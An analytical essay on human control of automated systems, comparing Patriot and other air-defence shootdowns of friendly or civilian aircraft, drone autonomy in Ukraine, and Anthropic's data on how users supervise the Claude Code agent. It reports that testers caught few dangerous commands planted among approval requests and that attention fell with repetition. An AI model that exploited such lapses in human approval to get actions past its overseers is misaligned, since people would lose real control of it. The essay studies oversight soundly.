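Air defence crews have had weapons that can fire by themselves since the 1980s. Drone units in Ukraine now hand over parts of an attack to machines, and programmers let AI agents edit files and run commands on their computers.

### Air defence systems that hit the wrong aircraft

At least 89 armed forces have air defence systems, which track objects by radar, identify them and can shoot them down. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated functions of 28 such systems and concluded that armed forces had gradually moved operators from controlling the weapon to watching it. Each software upgrade automated a little more, so nobody had to decide whether the whole change was acceptable. In their view, this practice has set a low standard for human control while diplomats were still debating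 what the standard should be.

They also studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

| System | Aircraft and deaths | Time to decide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, on the American cruiser *Vincennes* (1988) | Iran Air Flight 655, 290 dead | About 4 minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
| Patriot, US Army (2003) | A British Tornado and an American F-18, 3 dead | About 1 minute for the Tornado | The system took the Tornado for a missile and reported another missile that did not exist |
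| Buk, in eastern Ukraine (2014) | Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 298 dead | Unknown | The launcher was apparently working without its command vehicle and main radar |
| Tor-M1, Iran (2020) | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 176 dead | About 10 seconds | The operator took the airliner for a cruise missile, according to an Iranian commander |

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge what the airliner was. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the crew reported that the approaching aircraft was descending. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data through a data link but held fire because the aircraft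 wasn't behaving like a fighter.

In this case a person with four minutes to think chose the target, although the machine's display helped to mislead the crew. It isn't publicly known how much the Buk and the Tor did automatically. Bode and Watts suspect that the Tor's operator was firing manually, because an airliner does not fly like a cruise missile and the software would probably not have confused the two. The Iranian commander also said that the operator had tried to ask superiors for permission but could not reach them. That may be true, but Iran had an interest in describing the disaster as one person's mistake.

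The four cases are therefore uneven evidence against automation, but better evidence that operators often lack what they need to question the system's output. According to Bode and Watts, operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and be able to examine the machine's decision before accepting it. But Bode and Watts chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often crews with the same equipment decided correctly.

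### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot incidents are the best documented, partly because Hawley, an Army psychologist, had anticipated them. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. Automatic mode, in which the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

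Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where missiles and aircraft are easier to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and became very confident in it. The Army then cut the crews' training and used less experienced people. Hawley's 1992 paper on the dangers of this approach had little effect.

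The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official account of the first incident, which happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time:

1. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
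2. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world and not on the threat from Iraq.
3. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal and got no reply.
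4. The crew could not see the wider air traffic, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had only a radio relay through a nearby battery.
5. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. Both airmen died.

The crew followed the rules for self-defence and made the decision themselves, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. Their one independent check was also misleading, because the failed identification equipment made a friendly aircraft look hostile. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It also faulted the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without working identification equipment, so automation was only one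 of several causes.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Their precaution contributed to the next incident, on 2 April:

1. Commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.
2. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
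3. The tactical director, who was supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only meant to prepare for a launch.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, found an American F-18 instead, and destroyed it. The pilot died.

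A human step that commanders had added to prevent mistaken launches triggered one. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The director was in a similar position to the driver who suddenly gets control back from a car in difficult traffic.

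The Patriot had 11 engagements in that war, including these two incidents. That share is alarming, but it excludes the many friendly aircraft that the system tracked without firing at them. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery.

When the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, the general in charge described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through such a shift, and a Patriot crew has much less time to recover than factory operators do.

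Since 1987, American law has barred missile defences from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but according to Bode and Watts nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered a similar requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its settings.

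### Why short reaction times still favour automation

Hawley does not want armies to give up automatic modes. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and intercepting them is too complicated, for a person to direct each step. In a saturation attack, an enemy fires too many missiles at once for defenders to handle one by one. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each, the operator can check only 6 and the other 14 get through. An automatic system could respond to all 20, if it had enough interceptors.

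The same setting can be dangerous when no enemy missiles arrive. If 500 friendly aircraft flew past and the software mistook one in 250 of them for a missile, it would fire at two of them. Whether to use automatic mode therefore depends on what is likely to be in the sky as well as on the software's accuracy. In 2003, Patriot crews had few missiles to shoot at and many friendly aircraft overhead.

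Taking control back also carries risks. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force made Patriot units ask its permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so nobody died as a result, but he puts that down to luck.

The Army later changed its training to include false alarms like those of 2003, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley approved, but he thought training was still too short and objected that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes in situations they had not practised. He describes this as a "dangerous middle ground", in which machines are not reliable enough to work alone and people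 are not good enough at supervising them.

### Pressures towards autonomy in Ukraine

Drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides in Ukraine, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. Speed is one reason to delegate functions to them. Jamming, danger to operators, a shortage of soldiers and the large number of targets also push armies towards autonomy, though not always for the same functions.

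Jamming mainly affects navigation and the last part of an attack, and software can help with both without choosing what to attack. A drone that loses satellite navigation can still find its way by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Russia's V2U attack drone does this, and Ukrainian intelligence thinks it does so because Ukraine disrupts GPS so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. If jamming cuts the video link near the target, software can keep the drone on the target the operator has already picked.

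Danger to operators is a reason to move them further from the front. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. Remote control does not protect operators who have to work within reach of enemy drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, therefore wanted them to fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate goal. Even without full autonomy, flying from far behind the front would remove most of the danger while leaving every decision with the operator. In late 2025, Ukrainian officials said that armed ground robots had held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control.

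The shortage of soldiers is a stronger reason for autonomy, because a remotely controlled drone still needs a pilot. Fedorov said that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Drones can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. But if a pilot can fly only one at a time, the number of trained pilots limits how many Ukraine can use at once. An operator who only had to confirm targets might manage several.

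The number of targets mostly affects the work of finding them. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. According to the article, people still validate the targets and decide which ones are worth a munition. The article also raises the question of whether exhausted staff might rubber-stamp the software's suggestions. If a proper check took five minutes, 12,000 checks would take 1,000 hours, which is the work of 25 people on 40-hour weeks. An army can provide that many analysts if it considers the checks important. The harder problem is probably that targets appear in bursts and move before anyone has finished checking them.

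Interceptor drones come closest to the Patriot's automatic mode. The article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. But according to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptors in June 2026 whose operator picks the target and gives the order, after which the drone does the rest. The two descriptions may concern different models, or the ministry may have preferred to emphasise the human role. An attack on another drone puts fewer people at risk than an attack on the ground, so a mistake usually does less harm.

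| Function | Example | What people reportedly still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating | V2U compares camera images with stored terrain | Where to send the drone |
| Searching | Avengers picks out possible targets in footage | Which targets are valid and worth attacking |
| Guiding the final approach | Drones on both sides lock on to a target | Which target to lock on to |
| Intercepting drones | Octopus finds and destroys incoming drones | The rules, in advance |
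| Choosing a ground target | Tests by both sides | The area, the site or the kind of target |

Ukraine's official position is that people should make the final decision, and its deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI would make that decision easier (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Ukrainian rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a New Scientist report. The manufacturer whose quadcopters reportedly killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut wants those rules changed. He stands to gain from the change because he is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last stage. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine tested a system that selects its own targets, using it against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Unless the rules make an exception for tests,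 practice already differs from official policy.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts told The New York Times that the drone had chosen its own target. By their account, Russian operators sent it to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to pick the exact point to hit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the main evidence:

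- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. These held pictures of the terrain, and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

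If the officials are right about the antennas and the radio silence, nobody was steering the drone or approving its target at the end of the flight. A drone can also fly silently to a point programmed before launch, so the claim that this one chose its target depends on the code, which outsiders know only from the experts' description. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its target.

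Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone never reached the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a navigation failure, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall.

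People had also made the most important moral choice before the drone took off. If the Ukrainian account is correct, they sent a weapon to a petrol station in a city, where civilians were bound to be nearby. Delegating the last step did not create a responsibility gap for that decision, but it removed the chance that a pilot might see people on the screen and turn the drone away.

Zaporizhzhia's defenders have put up about 240 miles of netting against drones. They also seem to believe that the drones choose targets by image recognition, since they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse it.

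### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Programmers who delegate to an AI agent can usually undo its mistakes, and they leave far more detailed records than soldiers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. It measured two kinds of supervision. Users can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt when they want to change something. At the time, the agent asked for approval of every action by default.

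| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

An agent's turn lasts from when it starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

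Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users check each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The interpretation is plausible, but more interruptions need not mean more supervision. Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user interrupts 5 times and refuses 4 requests for approval. An experienced user who approves everything automatically has no requests to refuse and interrupts 9 times, so both users have objected equally often.

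Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32 per cent of those Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent, users had already got enough help. The company notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more input.

People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. One would expect the opposite if people kept the difficult work for themselves. Anthropic attributes the pattern to complex tasks having too many steps to approve one by one. The percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the records and sometimes recorded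 human involvement where there was none.

The agent also helps users supervise it by stopping to request clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A Patriot in automatic mode had no equivalent function, and it classified the Tornado as a missile without signalling any uncertainty to the crew. But an agent's requests help only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish that they do.

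Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement, reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. In a separate test, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted among the requests, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

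The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. The planted commands are better evidence because users should have refused them. The results suggest that users pay too little attention to requests from the start, and even less with repetition. The rejected plans suggest that people still use some judgement, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

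Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells the agent and published them to justify asking users for fewer approvals. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because the work was not their own and a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to real projects. The decline over a session is more believable because it fits what psychologists know about repetitive checking, though testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

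### When approval keeps its form but loses its substance

In several of these cases, a person took the action that the rules required but could not judge whether it was right, for reasons that differed from case to case.

| Case | What the person did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado | Launched the missile | Reliable information from outside the system |
| Patriot and F-18 | Ordered the launchers to ready | Awareness that this would fire a missile |
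| Tor and Flight 752, by Iran's account | Fired | Time, and contact with superiors |
| Avengers target lists | Validates targets | Perhaps time, depending on staffing |
| Coding agent after many requests | Approves one more command | Attention |

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. An extra minute might have saved the Tornado, but only because its flight path was about to change. The tactical director still would not have known what the order to bring the launchers to ready would do. More information would probably not help a programmer who has stopped reading the approval requests. Asking for fewer, more important approvals might help, and the difference between single actions and plans is some reason to expect that.

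Operators can become less attentive when they have too little work or too much. Patriot crews sat through hours in which nothing happened, while the testers answered request after request. Adding approvals can keep an idle operator attentive by giving them something to do, but too many approvals can make their attention lapse again.

The consequences of refusing also matter. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so holding fire seemed to put their own lives at risk. A programmer who refuses a command loses only a few seconds, so it is discouraging that programmers still approve so much. The problem is probably worse among soldiers who believe they are under attack.

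One way to test whether a supervisor's approval is a real check is to include some bad proposals and see whether the supervisor refuses them more often. A supervisor who refuses 4 of every 100 sound proposals and 5 of every 100 bad ones hardly distinguishes between them, so the approval adds little but delay. One who refuses 4 of every 100 sound proposals and 60 of every 100 bad ones is a real check, although both supervisors might approve about 96 per cent of all proposals if bad ones are rare. Armies can run this test in exercises, and Patriot training now includes the kind of false alarms the test would need.

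A programmer who lets an agent run without approving each action, but follows what it does and stops it when it goes wrong, may control it better than one who clicks to approve every request. This works because most software can be tested before anyone relies on it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample from other companies' agents were irreversible. The argument is much weaker for weapons, because once a missile has hit the wrong aircraft, correcting the mistake cannot save the people aboard.

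### Motives and missing comparisons

Programmers who start approving an agent's actions automatically may have come to trust it or may be tired of clicking, and the usage records don't show which. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a steady build-up of trust, but boredom could produce the same curve. The rate could also rise without anyone changing their mind, if people who dislike delegating stop using the product and only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would rule out this last explanation, and asking them why they switched would give at least some of their reasons.

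Accident inquiries provide better evidence of motives, because investigators can interview the people involved. British investigators had witness statements and knew what the Patriot crew had learned in training. But trust in the system, fear of an incoming missile and obedience to training would all have led the crew to fire, so the firing itself doesn't show which motive they had. In Ukraine, most of the published reasons come from ministers, commanders and manufacturers, who also need to persuade allies, voters or buyers. A drone pilot might give a different reason for switching on automatic guidance, such as having lost several drones to jamming.

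It is even harder to know what would have happened without the automation. In semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired a missile at the F-18. The crew would have had to authorise a launch, but might well have done so, because their screens showed a ballistic missile. Over Zaporizhzhia, a drone flown by a remote pilot might have cleared the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people, or might have lost its radio link and crashed somewhere empty.

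The captain of the frigate *Sides* had the same radar data at the same moment as the captain of the *Vincennes* but decided differently, which allows a rare comparison. However, the *Vincennes* was in the middle of a gunfight and had a different crew, so Aegis may not explain the difference. For coding agents, a company could make a much cleaner comparison by randomly assigning approval settings to new users and counting the harmful actions that follow. An army could do something similar in exercises, but it could not reasonably randomise its air defence settings during a war.
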